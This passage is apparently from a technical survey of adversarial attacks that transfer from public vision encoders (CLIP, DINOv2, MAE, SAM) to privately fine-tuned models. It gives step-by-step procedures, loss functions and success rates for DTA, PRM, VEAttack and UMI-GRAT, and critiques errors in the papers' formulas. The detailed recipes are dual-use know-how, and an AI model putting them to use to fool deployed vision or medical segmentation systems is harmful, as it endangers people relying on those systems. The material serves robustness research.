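Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, looked for perturbations that push an image far from its class rather than ones that act on a stable layer. They observed that a large change in an encoder's features may only move an image within its own class. They also saw examples that left their class in the base model's feature space but returned to it after fine-tuning shifted the boundaries. A perturbation that pushes an image well past the boundary is more likely to survive such a shift.

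The AdvEncoder attack trains a generator that turns one fixed noise input into one universal perturbation. One term in the training loss makes a perturbed image's features less similar to those of the clean original and more similar to those of other images. Another term rewards changes to the image's fine texture, on which networks rely heavily. A third keeps the perturbation small. The attacker does not need the pretraining or fine-tuning data, and the default attack used CIFAR-10 as a substitute.

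With a per-pixel budget of 10, AdvEncoder's average success rate against classifiers built on fourteen kinds of pretrained encoder ranged from 61% to 88%. The same framework also produces adversarial patches, visible squares covering 3% of the image, and their average success rate exceeded 90%. A patch can change its pixels by any amount, so the two results are not directly comparable.

Zhou and colleagues also compared AdvEncoder with PAP on six encoders. AdvEncoder's universal perturbation averaged 56%, and the best version of PAP averaged 42%. The comparison favours AdvEncoder, because Ban and Dong designed PAP to use the pretraining data, and the attacker in this test had only CIFAR-10 images for encoders pretrained on ImageNet. Zhou and colleagues also tested full fine-tuning of the encoder as a possible defence, on one kind of encoder. The attack still worked well, but most of their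 evidence comes from classifiers whose encoders had not been fully fine-tuned.

### Steering the model to a chosen answer

PAP and AdvEncoder only try to make the target wrong. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, tried to choose the wrong answer as well, which is awkward when the attacker doesn't know what labels the target uses. They use an example in place of a label. The attacker picks a "threat image", and a generator $G$ learns to add noise that gives any input $x$ nearly the same features as the threat image $x_t$:

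$$\min_G \; 2\,\big\|f_{\text{enc}}(x+G(x)) - f_{\text{enc}}(x_t)\big\|_2 + \|G(x)\|_2.$$

If the features match, any output layer that takes them as input must give both images the same label. The attack counts as a success when the labels match, so the target model doesn't need a class for the object in the threat image. With a picture of a sheep as the threat image, the attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 test image, even though CIFAR-10 has no sheep class.

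The attack used ten kinds of encoder, all pretrained on CIFAR-10. When the attacker trained the generator on a set of animal photographs, the target gave the chosen label to between 95% and 99% of images, depending on the dataset. When the attacker trained it on CIFAR-10 instead, the rate was 100% on CIFAR-10 but only 61% on the animal photographs.

Unlike the earlier generators, this one produces different noise for each image. Lei and colleagues also optimised a single shared noise pattern for the same goal. Its average success on the three datasets was 35%, 76% and 9%, compared with above 99% on each for the generator. A universal perturbation is much better suited to making many different images fail than to making them all look like one particular image, because the first takes less precision.

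The attack also worked after the whole encoder was fine-tuned. On models tuned for STL-10, another set of small photographs, the average rate was above 99% for five kinds of encoder and 84% for the sixth. Lei and colleagues explain that the encoder's weights barely changed because pretraining had already brought them close to convergence. They limit the noise but give no figure for the limit, so these rates are hard to compare with those of attacks that have a stated noise budget.

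### The Downstream Transfer Attack, step by step

PAP is based on the assumption that the first layer is the best place to attack in every model. Zheng and colleagues dropped that assumption in their Downstream Transfer Attack (DTA), which selects which layers to target. DTA works on vision transformers and computes a separate perturbation for each image. Each layer of a vision transformer outputs a list of numbers, called a token, for each image patch, and usually one extra token, the class token, that represents the whole image.

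DTA measures damage at layer $k$ by the average token cosine similarity (ATCS) between the clean image $x$ and the perturbed image $x'$:

$$\mathrm{ATCS}^k(x,x') = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \cos\big(f^k(x)_t,\; f^k(x')_t\big).$$

The cosine is 1 when two tokens point in the same direction, whatever their lengths, and 0 when they are at right angles. A low average means the attack has turned most tokens away from their clean directions.

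Averaging the cosine similarity over tokens gives a different result from joining the tokens into one long vector. Suppose an image has two tokens, (10, 0) and (0, 1), and the attack leaves the first alone but turns the second into (1, 0). The cosine of the joined vectors is 100/101, or 0.99, close to the value of 1 for no change. The average over tokens is 0.5, because the small token counts as much as the large one. Zheng and colleagues also favor averaging because cosines between very long vectors tend to converge to the same value. Joining a layer's 197 tokens of 768 numbers each, for example, gives a vector of 151,296 numbers.

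For a model with 12 layers, the attack runs as follows, with a budget of 10:

1. Add random noise to the image, then take three gradient-sign steps that lower the ATCS at layer 1.
2. If the ATCS at layer 1 is now below a threshold of 0.25, stop and use this image.
3. Otherwise, start again from fresh noise and take 20 steps that lower the sum of the ATCS values at layers 4 to 12.
4. Rank those nine layers by their ATCS and keep the four with the lowest values.
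5. Start once more from fresh noise and take 20 steps that lower the sum over those four layers. Use the result.

The ATCS is a loss to minimise, so each step has to subtract the sign of its gradient. The paper prints the update with a plus sign, which would make the features more alike.

Steps 3 and 4 save time because DTA needs at most 43 attack steps, while attacking each of the 12 layers separately for 20 steps would take 240. Zheng and colleagues found that a joint attack ranks the middle and deep layers in much the same order as separate attacks. The procedure never tries layers 2 and 3 of a 12-layer model, but that probably matters little, since a model that is weak there tends to be weak at layer 1 too.

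Which layers were weakest depended on the pretraining method. In the MAE model, attacks on layers 1 to 3 reduced the similarity most. The weakest layers were 7 to 9 in a model pretrained with DINO, which learns to give matching outputs for different views of one image, and 11 and 12 in a model pretrained with AugReg, which learns from labelled images. Zheng and colleagues suggest that MAE depends on its shallow features because its deeper layers gradually rebuild the image from them, whereas the other two methods group images into clusters in their deeper layers.

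This explains why PAP's results vary so much by base model. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, PAP made fully fine-tuned models err on 94.7% of images when they were built on MAE, but on only 34.4% with AugReg and 23.0% with DINO. The first layer may well have been the most stable in those last two models, but damage there did not spread far enough to change most answers.

A good target layer has to be easy to disturb in the base model and still work in much the same way after fine-tuning. Measured by similarity, AugReg's weakest layers were the last two, but when Zheng and colleagues compared attacks on single layers, targeting a middle layer worked best against fine-tuned models for both AugReg and DINO. This may be because the last layers also change most in fine-tuning, as Ban and Dong found.

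### Full fine-tuning, LoRA and AdaptFormer

Zheng and colleagues attacked models tuned in three ways: full fine-tuning, LoRA, and AdaptFormer, which attaches small adapters alongside a transformer's fully connected layers. The table gives average attack success rates over ten datasets. The first three rows also average over the three pretraining methods, and the last three break down DTA's result. NRDM is an older attack that increases the ordinary distance between one layer's features and their clean values.

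| Attack success rate (%) | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | AdaptFormer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PAP | 50.72 | 63.22 | 66.50 |
| NRDM | 82.49 | 85.81 | 92.53 |
| DTA | 93.11 | 95.22 | 95.32 |
| DTA, AugReg base | 96.44 | 95.78 | 95.15 |
| DTA, MAE base | 94.77 | 95.57 | 94.90 |
| DTA, DINO base | 88.13 | 94.32 | 95.90 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that parameter-efficient tuning leaves models more vulnerable than full fine-tuning does. They argue that the frozen weights preserve more of the base model's features and their weaknesses. To check this, they compared the features that the base and tuned models compute at layer 8 for the same image. The features were more similar with parameter-efficient tuning than with full fine-tuning, and more similar for adversarial images than for clean ones. The latter result suggests that the disturbance passes from one model to the other largely intact.

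This explanation is plausible, but DTA's averages support it only weakly. Almost all of the rise from 93% to 95% comes from the DINO models, and the order reverses for AugReg. Rates this close to 100% also leave little room for differences. The tuning methods differ more clearly under PAP, a weaker attack. Against the DINO models, PAP succeeded on 23.0% of images after full fine-tuning, 48.7% after LoRA and 56.7% after AdaptFormer.

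The rates include images that the models got wrong without any attack. On FGVC, a set of aircraft photographs, the fully tuned MAE model got 52% of clean images wrong. Across all datasets and pretraining methods, clean errors averaged about 14% for full fine-tuning and for LoRA, and 16% for AdaptFormer. Clean errors could therefore explain part of AdaptFormer's slightly higher rate under DTA, but not the differences under PAP.

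Zheng and colleagues also attacked an object detector and a segmentation model, both fine-tuned from MAE. DTA cut the detector's mean average precision, a score out of 100, from 51.5 to 35.6, and PAP cut it to 35.7. For segmentation, the overlap with the correct regions fell from 48.1 to 15.5 with DTA and to 17.5 with PAP. When the first layer is the weak point, DTA, which tailors a perturbation to each image, is only slightly more effective than PAP, which uses a universal one. DTA's advantage comes mostly from base models whose weak point is elsewhere.

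As with PAP, some settings depended on knowledge of the target. Zheng and colleagues tuned every attack and reported its best result. Their comparison of model sizes is also unreliable because its figures for the medium-sized model don't match the main results.

### Turning every patch away from its meaning

In *As Firm As Their Foundations*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024) attacked models built on CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions so that a picture and a matching text get similar features. Developers use CLIP's image encoder in many kinds of system, some of which use only certain layers, while others pass its features to a language model. An attacker cannot tell which layers matter, so Hu and colleagues attacked every layer.

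Their method, Patch Representation Misalignment (PRM), lowers

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PRM}} = \sum_{l}\sum_{p} \cos\big(f_l(x)_p,\; f_l(x')_p\big),$$

where $l$ runs over the layers and $p$ over the tokens. The loss is close to DTA's, without the choice of layers. Each patch gets its own term, so the attack has to disturb the whole picture, including the background. Hu and colleagues used a budget of 8 and 250 steps, and resized the image at random during the search so that the perturbation would work at several resolutions.

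Hu and colleagues tested PRM on more than 20 models for segmentation, object detection, captioning and answering questions about pictures. The segmentation and detection models were "open-vocabulary", meaning a user can name the objects to find. They computed the perturbations on two CLIP encoders, the vision transformer ViT-B/16 and the convolutional network ConvNeXt-L. In the table, lower scores mean a more harmful attack.

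| Target and its listed encoder | Clean score | ViT-B/16 surrogate | ConvNeXt-L surrogate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAN, segmentation (ViT-B) | 54.1 | 6.1 | 30.8 |
| ZegFormer, segmentation (ViT-B) | 41.3 | 9.1 | 7.6 |
| FC-CLIP, segmentation (ConvNeXt-L) | 57.0 | 24.8 | 0.9 |
| Detic, detection of familiar classes (ViT-B/16) | 51.1 | 20.1 | 15.4 |
| LLaVA, captioning (ViT-L/14) | 106.9 | 57.0 | 84.7 |
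| LLaVA, question answering (ViT-L/14) | 54.1 | 37.6 | 50.2 |

The attacks harmed question answering least, and Hu and colleagues suggest that such models can often predict the answer from the wording of the question. Detectors were harmed more on classes absent from their own training, where the best attack left 14% of the clean score, compared with 29% on familiar classes. A detector has to rely on what CLIP learned in pretraining to recognise a new class, so damage to CLIP's features affects new classes more.

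Further tests support both parts of the design. PRM cut one segmentation model's score from 46.2 to 4.2. The score fell only to 12.1 when all the tokens were joined into one vector before taking the cosine, and to 10.2 when the attack targeted a single middle layer. Zheng and colleagues found that attacking all layers worked about as well as DTA for DINO and AugReg, but less well for MAE. Attacking every layer is reasonable when the attacker doesn't know how the target uses the encoder, but it uses part of the attack budget on layers that may not matter.

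### When the wrong surrogate works better

In the table, the surrogate with the target's own architecture does the most harm to SAN and FC-CLIP, as one would expect. But perturbations computed on ConvNeXt-L do more harm than those computed on the matching ViT-B/16 to seven other models: ZegFormer, another segmentation model called ZSSeg, and the five detectors that Hu and colleagues list with a ViT-B/16 encoder.

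A convolutional network and a transformer share no weights, so inherited weights cannot explain why ConvNeXt-L's perturbations worked on these models. Hu and colleagues point to pretraining, since both encoders learned to match pictures with text and may have picked up the same non-robust features. They tested this with encoders of the same two designs trained to classify ImageNet instead. The segmentation model with a clean score of 46.2 fell to 4.2 under perturbations from the CLIP transformer, but only to 24.4 under those from the ImageNet transformer. With ConvNeXt-L, it fell to 23.3 for the CLIP version and 35.7 for the ImageNet version. The kind of pretraining therefore made a large difference even when the architecture was the same.

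Inherited weights may still add to the effect. The matching surrogate did far more damage to SAN, leaving it at 6.1, compared with 30.8 for the other surrogate. Something SAN shares with ViT-B/16 must account for that gap, and it could be the weights or the architecture alone. These results cannot separate the two causes, because Hu and colleagues call a surrogate "matching" when the architecture is the same, and different groups have separately trained CLIP models of the same architecture. Hu and colleagues list the ViT-B surrogate in one table as trained on LAION, a public collection of pictures and captions, but a target could have started from different weights.

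### Patch tokens and the class token

Vision transformers also let an attacker choose between targeting the class token, which classifiers often use, and the patch tokens. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, compared these options on DINOv2, a successor to DINO. They froze the encoder, trained separate output layers for classification and segmentation, and attacked the encoder's final features without using either output layer. They subtracted the average feature vector before measuring cosine similarity, because the features of some encoders all lie to one side of the origin and would otherwise look similar regardless of the attack.

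Attacking the class token of a small DINOv2 model cut classification accuracy from 96.3% to 7.9% and the segmentation score from 81.4 to 19.2. Attacking the patch tokens cut them to 0.1% and 11.6. Attacks that used one of the output layers were slightly stronger on their own task but didn't always carry over to other tasks. The one designed for segmentation, for example, left classification accuracy at 40.6%.

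Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VEAttack*, reached the same choice for large vision-language models, which pass an image encoder's patch tokens through a connecting layer to a language model. The attacker needs only the image encoder, in this case a CLIP model, and lowers the cosine similarity between its clean and perturbed patch tokens. For a linear connecting layer with weight matrix $W$, they prove that a change $\Delta z$ in the tokens reaches the language model with size at least

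$$\sigma_{\min}(W)\,\|\Delta z\|,$$

where $\sigma_{\min}(W)$ is the smallest factor by which $W$ scales any direction. If that factor is above zero, the layer cannot cancel the disturbance completely. The bound doesn't guarantee a wrong answer, since the factor may be tiny and the language model may ignore the change.

A second result concerns attacks on the class token, which change the image and so also change the patch tokens. Mei and colleagues bound this indirect effect at roughly $3/\sqrt{n}$ of the effect of an equally strong direct attack on the patch tokens, where $n$ is the number of patch tokens. Their CLIP model has 256, so the indirect effect is at most about a fifth as large. PRM's tests are consistent with this, as attacking only the class tokens left a segmentation score of 22.2, while attacking all tokens left 4.2.

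Mei and colleagues used budgets of 2 and 4, well below those of the other attacks. They report performance drops of up to 94.5% in captioning and 75.7% in question answering, using about an eighth of the computing time of an attack on the whole model. They also found that perturbations computed on encoders hardened against adversarial examples transferred better to other models. VEAttack's setting is easier than one where the target uses a private fine-tuned encoder, because the encoder under attack is part of the target. The main results therefore show how far damage to a shared encoder spreads, but give little evidence about whether that damage persists when the encoder's weights change.

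### The same attack after fine-tuning the encoder

Pulfer and colleagues did test this, by fine-tuning DINOv2, MAE and a third encoder, MSN, to classify ImageNet, once with LoRA and once by updating every weight. They then attacked the fine-tuned models with perturbations computed on the public encoders. The table gives accuracy under attack on Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised ImageNet classes.

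| Accuracy under attack (%) | Encoder unchanged | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2 | 0.2 | 10.4 | 92.4 |
| MAE | 6.2 | 15.6 | 87.3 |
| MSN | 9.9 | 14.0 | 84.5 |

Pulfer and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues both found that LoRA gave almost no protection, but their results for full fine-tuning differ sharply. Zheng and colleagues' attack, DTA, made fully tuned MAE models err on 95% of images, while the MAE model erred on only 13% under Pulfer and colleagues' attack.

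Several differences could explain this. Pulfer and colleagues limited the typical (root-mean-square) change to about 2.6 levels out of 255, whereas DTA may change every value by up to 10. They attacked the encoder's final features, where fine-tuning changes the weights most, while DTA attacks MAE at its first layer when possible. They also fine-tuned on ImageNet, which is much larger than most of the datasets in the DTA study and may have moved the weights further. Neither study varied these factors one at a time. The results do rule out a general claim that full fine-tuning keeps the base model's weaknesses, or that it removes them.

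The study also provides some of the evidence for inheritance that Hu and colleagues' tests lack. Pulfer and colleagues tested their perturbations on 18 separately pretrained encoders with classifiers trained on ImageNet, and found that the perturbations rarely transferred between them and did so in no clear pattern. Transfer was more likely between encoders of different sizes pretrained with the same method, but still unreliable. However, the perturbations did work on LoRA-tuned versions of the encoder they came from. Since all these models classified the same kind of images, shared data alone is unlikely to explain the difference, and the frozen weights are a more natural explanation.

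Full fine-tuning changes those weights, so an attack that follows the public encoder's gradient may go in the wrong direction. None of the searches described so far corrects for this, although PAP is designed to avoid the problem by using only the first layer. UMI-GRAT, Xia and colleagues' attack on models derived from SAM, is designed to account for the change in the gradient.

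## How fine-tuning changes the attack gradient, and a search that allows for it

Fine-tuning changes an encoder's gradient, so the best attack direction on the private model differs from the one computed on the public model. The gap between the two directions is called the gradient deviation. To account for this deviation, UMI-GRAT, the attack by Xia and colleagues, extends MI-FGSM with a precomputed starting perturbation and a loss that simulates unknown changes to the network.

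### What a wrong direction costs

Nafez and colleagues work out the cost for small perturbations. Let $g_b$ and $g_t$ be the gradients of the base model's loss and the fine-tuned model's loss. Under the ℓ∞ budget, the base model's sign step raises the fine-tuned model's loss by this share of what the fine-tuned model's own sign step would achieve:

$$\frac{g_t \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_b)}{\|g_t\|_1}.$$

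Each pixel adds to this share if the two gradients have the same sign there and subtracts from it if the signs differ, in proportion to the size of the fine-tuned model's gradient at that pixel. If the budget limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation instead, the share would be the cosine of the angle between the two gradients.

The cosine is the usual measure of how well two models' gradients agree. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) averages it over a set of images and cites earlier work that found transfer more likely when the gradients are positively aligned. The cosine is only a rough guide to how well sign attacks transfer. For the gradients (3, 1, −2) and (2, −1, −2) in the earlier linear example, the cosine is 0.80, but the base model's sign step achieves a share of only 0.6.

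### The deviation, layer by layer

Xia and colleagues trace the deviation to the layers where it arises. Suppose the public encoder has $m$ layers, and layer $i$ turns the previous layer's output $y^{i-1}$ into $y^i = f^i(y^{i-1})$, with $y^0 = x$. Each fine-tuned layer can be written as the old layer plus a change:

$$f^i_\tau(y) = f^i(y) + h^i(y).$$

This is exact, because $h^i$ is defined as whatever fine-tuning added. If the layer were a single matrix tuned with LoRA, $h^i(y)$ would be $BAy$. The attacker doesn't know $h^i$.

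The chain rule gives the gradient of the whole encoder as a product of one matrix per layer. Let $J_i$ be the matrix that records how each output of the old layer $i$ responds to each of its inputs, and let $H_i$ be the same for the change $h^i$. Let $v$ be the gradient of the feature distance with respect to the encoder's final output, written as a row. The two attack gradients are then

$$g_b = v\,J_m \cdots J_1, \qquad g_t = v\,(J_m + H_m)\cdots(J_1 + H_1),$$

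and the deviation is $g_t - g_b$. With two layers, multiplying out the brackets gives

$$g_t - g_b = v J_2 H_1 + v H_2 J_1 + v H_2 H_1.$$

The term $vJ_2H_1$ is the effect of the first layer's change, passed through the old second layer. The term $vH_2J_1$ is the effect of the second layer's change, and $vH_2H_1$ appears only because both layers changed.

Here is a made-up case with two input values:

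$$v = (1, 0), \quad J_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad J_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad H_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad H_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -0.8 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

| Term | Input 1 | Input 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base gradient, $vJ_2J_1$ | 2 | 1 |
| Change in layer 1 only, $vJ_2H_1$ | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Change in layer 2 only, $vH_2J_1$ | 0 | −0.8 |
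| Both changes, $vH_2H_1$ | −0.4 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned gradient (sum) | 2.1 | −0.3 |

Together, the two changes make the second input's gradient negative, though either alone would leave it positive, at 0.5 or 0.2. A sign step computed on the base model therefore moves that input in the wrong direction.

With $m$ layers, the deviation has $2^m - 1$ terms. For 12 layers that is 4,095 terms, 12 of which contain the change to only one layer. If fine-tuning changes every layer only slightly, those 12 terms make up most of the deviation.

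The formula omits part of the real deviation because Xia and colleagues evaluate both gradients at the private model's internal values and use the same $v$ for both. An attacker running the public encoder gets that encoder's internal values, which differ from the private model's from the second layer onward. These differences affect the gradient because a nonlinear layer's response depends on its input. A ReLU unit, for instance, passes on changes when its input is positive and blocks them when it is negative. A change in layer 1 that pushes this input below zero also alters $J_2$, even if fine-tuning left layer 2's weights unchanged, so freezing a layer's weights doesn't guarantee that its contribution to the gradient stays the same.

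### How small turns add up

If each of 12 layers turned the gradient by 5 degrees, all in the same plane and the same direction, the total turn would be 60 degrees, which has a cosine of 0.5. Under a Euclidean budget, the attacker would then get half the rise in loss that the private gradient would give. Under the ℓ∞ budget, about a third of the pixels would move in the wrong direction if the gradients' entries were normally distributed.

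That is the aligned case, and real changes need not add up this way. If each layer turned the gradient by 5 degrees in a new direction, perpendicular to the earlier ones, the cosine would be $(\cos 5°)^{12}$, or about 0.96, and the total angle only 17 degrees. Turns in opposite directions could cancel. The derivation shows how a deviation can build up over many layers, but its size depends on the particular fine-tuned model. Xia and colleagues infer from the differences in data and training objective that the cosine between the public and private gradients is far below 1.

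### A loss that imitates unknown fine-tuning

The attacker doesn't know $H_i$, so Xia and colleagues replace it with a random multiple of the old layer's matrix, $\varepsilon_i \cdot J_i$, where $\varepsilon_i$ is Gaussian noise (not the budget $\varepsilon$). They look for a perturbation that still works when the gradient varies at random, hoping it will also work under the variation that fine-tuning causes.

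The noise has to differ from one matrix entry to another. If each $\varepsilon_i$ were a single number, the new gradient would be the old one multiplied by $(1+\varepsilon_1)(1+\varepsilon_2)\cdots$. As long as this product is positive, it would change the gradient's length but not its direction, so a sign step would be the same.

They then simplify the noisy gradient by dropping every term that contains two or more noise factors. For two layers, this should leave

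$$v J_2 J_1 + v J_2(\varepsilon_1 \cdot J_1) + v(\varepsilon_2 \cdot J_2) J_1.$$

The simplified formula in the paper, its equation 17, gives for two layers

$$v J_2 J_1 + v\,\varepsilon_1 + v\,\varepsilon_2 J_1.$$

The second expression doesn't follow from the first, because its term for layer 1 is missing the factor $J_2$, which carries a disturbance in the first layer through to the output. The other change, from $\varepsilon_2 \cdot J_2$ to $\varepsilon_2$, could be a change of notation, with the layer's own matrix absorbed into the noise. In a deeper network, each noise term loses the matrices of all the later layers. The simplified formula is a new approximation, in which noise connects each intermediate layer directly to the final features.

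One argument for this shortcut, which the paper doesn't make, is that each block of a transformer adds its result to its input, so part of any disturbance reaches the end without passing through the later blocks' computations. The shortcut keeps that part and ignores the rest.

The loss used in the attack follows the simplified formula. Let $d_i$ be the difference between the perturbed and clean images' features at the output of layer $i$. The gradient robust loss is

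$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GR}} = \Big\| d_m + \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i=1}^{m-1} \varepsilon_i \cdot d_i \Big\|_p.$$

Without the noise, this would be the ordinary feature-space attack, which increases $d_m$. The noise adds a random mixture of the intermediate differences, which the attack draws once per step. With the noise, making one adversarial image took 0.36 seconds on average, compared with 0.32 for plain MI-FGSM.

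It helps to see what the loss rewards on average. If the noise has mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, is independent for every entry, and the norm is the ordinary squared length, the cross terms average to zero and

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GR}}^2\big] = \|d_m\|^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{(m-1)^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\|d_i\|^2.$$

On average, then, the loss rewards disturbing every layer, much like the losses used in attacks on intermediate layers. A perturbation that disturbs many layers may transfer well simply because fine-tuning changes some of them very little, so the noise could help even if it doesn't resemble fine-tuning. A direct test would compare $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GR}}$ with a loss that adds the layers' differences using fixed weights, but Xia and colleagues don't report one. They also don't state the mean and variance of their noise, and a nonzero mean would make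 the loss even more like a fixed sum.

The method models fine-tuning as random noise instead of measuring it. Real fine-tuning has more structure. When a single matrix is tuned with rank-4 LoRA, the change can act in at most four directions, whereas independent noise spreads over all of them. Xia and colleagues had the private models' weights and could have compared the actual changes with the noise, but they compared attacks on CT scans instead. They attacked the public SAM and the medical SAM separately, with full access to each model's weights, and measured the cosine between the two perturbations. The perturbations were more alike with the gradient robust loss than with MI-FGSM or with ILPD, an attack on intermediate features. This shows that the new loss leads to directions on which the two models agree more, but it does not show why.

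### The universal meta-initialization

The method also chooses where the search starts, which matters because a ten-step attack can't move far. Xia and colleagues prepare a single perturbation $\delta$, the universal meta-initialization (UMI), as the starting point. Like any universal perturbation, it should change the encoder's features by more than a threshold $\lambda$ on most images. A few more steps from it on a particular image should also produce a strong attack.

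Ideally, the second goal would use the fine-tuned models and their data. The attacker has neither, so they use the public encoder in place of the average of its fine-tuned versions, and natural photographs in place of the task's images. The UMI therefore contains no information about fine-tuning. How well it works against a private model depends on how much of the public encoder's general weakness that model has kept.

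To combine the two goals, the method borrows a training procedure called Reptile. Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, designed it to find starting weights from which a network learns new tasks quickly. Reptile trains briefly on a task, moves the starting weights part of the way toward the trained ones, and repeats this with other tasks. Here the perturbation takes the place of the weights and the two goals take the place of tasks:

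$$\delta \leftarrow \delta + \eta \cdot \frac{1}{2}\Big[(\tilde\delta_1 - \delta) + (\tilde\delta_2 - \delta)\Big].$$

The procedure takes five gradient-sign steps on an image for the copy $\tilde\delta_1$. It searches for the smallest addition that pushes the image's features past the threshold for $\tilde\delta_2$. The step size $\eta$ is 1, so the new $\delta$ is the average of the two copies. For example, if a pixel of $\delta$ is at 4 and the two copies end at 8 and 5 for that pixel, its new value is 6.5.

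The training set contained 20,000 natural images, half from ImageNet and half from SA-1B, the collection used to train SAM. The procedure ran offline for seven rounds on the encoder of ViT-H, the largest version of SAM. The printed algorithm starts from $\delta = 0$, where the feature distance has no gradient, so a working version presumably adds a little noise first.

Xia and colleagues say they chose Reptile because it increases the inner product between the gradients of the two goals. With a large inner product, a step that helps with one goal would also help with the other. But when Nichol and colleagues expand several training steps, they find a term that increases the inner product only between gradients on different batches of data from the *same* task. Reptile combines the results for different tasks only by averaging, and the analysis gives no such term between tasks. For the UMI,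 this suggests that the gradients for different images may come to agree within each goal, which still helps a universal perturbation. Even this conclusion applies only loosely, because the analysis assumes ordinary small gradient steps and the attack uses sign steps with clipping.

### The complete attack

For each new image, UMI-GRAT combines the two parts as follows, with a budget of 10:

1. Compute one sign step of size 4 meant to bring the average of the image's features closer to the average for natural images.
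2. Add this step to the UMI and clip the sum to the budget.
3. From there, take ten MI-FGSM steps of size 2 that increase the gradient robust loss on the public encoder.

Step 1 exists because the UMI was learned on photographs and may suit a CT scan poorly. The printed formula adds the sign of the gradient of the distance between the two averages, which would push the averages further apart. The formula needs to subtract that sign to bring them together.

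### Results on SAM's fine-tuned models

Xia and colleagues attacked the LoRA-tuned medical model and the adapter-tuned shadow model described earlier, along with an adapter-tuned model that outlines camouflaged objects. They compared UMI-GRAT with five existing attacks under the same limits. Of these, DMI-FGSM and BSR randomly alter the image during the search, PGN searches for regions where the loss stays high, and ILPD works on intermediate features.

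The table gives the Dice score for CT scans. For camouflaged objects, it gives the structural similarity between the predicted and true outlines, from 0 to 1, on three datasets. Lower scores and a higher shadow error mean the attack did more harm.

| Attack | CT Dice | Shadow error (%) | COD10K | CAMO | CHAMELEON |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81.88 | 1.43 | 0.883 | 0.847 | 0.896 |
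| MI-FGSM | 40.83 | 4.31 | 0.372 | 0.331 | 0.352 |
| DMI-FGSM | 34.51 | 4.39 | 0.435 | 0.395 | 0.416 |
| PGN | 43.15 | 5.16 | 0.368 | 0.336 | 0.340 |
| BSR | 25.7 | 5.20 | 0.414 | 0.372 | 0.402 |
| ILPD | 33.65 | 4.40 | 0.366 | 0.310 | 0.327 |
| UMI-GRAT | 5.22 | 12.46 | 0.360 | 0.329 | 0.332 |

A Dice score of 5.22 on CT scans means that the predicted organs hardly overlap with the real ones, while the best earlier attack left a score of 25.7. The shadow error of 12.46% is nearly three times the error under MI-FGSM, but the model still works far better than SAM did before adaptation. *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar shadow error for UMI-GRAT, 11.96%.

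On camouflaged objects, all the methods do about equally well. By structural similarity, ILPD was stronger than UMI-GRAT on CAMO and CHAMELEON. Xia and colleagues say their method performs best on CHAMELEON, which is true by their other measure, mean absolute error per pixel (0.293 against 0.287), but not by structural similarity.

Random variation in the attack doesn't explain the large gaps. In five runs with different random seeds on a subset of the images, the Dice score was 31.35 ± 1.11 under MI-FGSM and 2.01 ± 0.28 under UMI-GRAT. The shadow error was 3.05 ± 0.26 under MI-FGSM and 10.10 ± 0.28 under UMI-GRAT. The runs don't measure how much the results would vary if somebody fine-tuned SAM again on the same data, or on another hospital's scans.

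UMI-GRAT can also be combined with the other attacks, with mixed results. Adding it to ILPD lowered the Dice score to 3.52 and raised the shadow error to 15.56%. Adding it to PGN gave the highest shadow error, 33.98%, but only 16.41% on the subset. Adding it to DMI-FGSM raised the shadow error to 5.48%, less than half of what UMI-GRAT achieves alone.

### Which part does the work

Xia and colleagues tested each part separately. The last two columns of the table give the structural similarity and mean absolute error on COD10K, both multiplied by 100. A higher mean absolute error means a more harmful attack.

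| Search | CT Dice | Shadow error (%) | Similarity | Absolute error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MI-FGSM | 40.83 | 4.31 | 37.17 | 21.41 |
| with the UMI only | 37.54 | 4.72 | 36.11 | 24.74 |
| with the loss only | 6.34 | 8.07 | 36.90 | 21.78 |
| with both | 5.22 | 12.46 | 36.0 | 24.8 |

On CT scans, the gradient robust loss lowers the Dice score by 34 points on its own, and the UMI lowers it by 3. On camouflaged objects, the two together produce only a small gain, nearly all of it from the UMI.

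On shadows, the UMI and the new loss together add more error than the sum of their separate gains. The UMI alone adds 0.4 points and the loss alone adds 3.8, but together they add 8.2. With PGN as the basic search, the separate gains are 1.3 and 5.2 points and the joint gain is 28.8. Perhaps the UMI places the search in a part of the budget that the new loss can exploit but the ordinary loss can't. The step toward natural-image features may also contribute, since the ablation doesn't test it separately.

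The UMI was learned on ViT-H, but the medical model uses ViT-B, a smaller version of SAM with its own weights. This mismatch puts the UMI at a disadvantage on the CT scans that is unrelated to fine-tuning. The UMI's weak effect there could come from the mismatch, the unfamiliar images, or both. The mismatch can't be the only cause, because the UMI alone also had little effect on the shadow model, which uses ViT-H.

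### Distance from the pretraining data

The pattern fits the idea that the deviation grows as the new task gets further from the pretraining data. Camouflaged animals appear in ordinary photographs, and outlining them is close to what SAM already does, so the public gradient needs little correction. The encoder has to change more for CT scans, so a search that tolerates some deviation can help much more.

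Xia and colleagues support this by measuring the features themselves. On CT scans and shadows, MI-FGSM moved the public encoder's features a long way but the private encoder's much less. On camouflaged objects, the two distances were nearly equal. With UMI-GRAT, the difference between them was small on all three tasks. These measurements are better evidence than the task scores because they rule out the decoder as the cause. They also address the concern that the attacks look alike on camouflaged objects only because the outlines are already too bad for any attack to make much worse.

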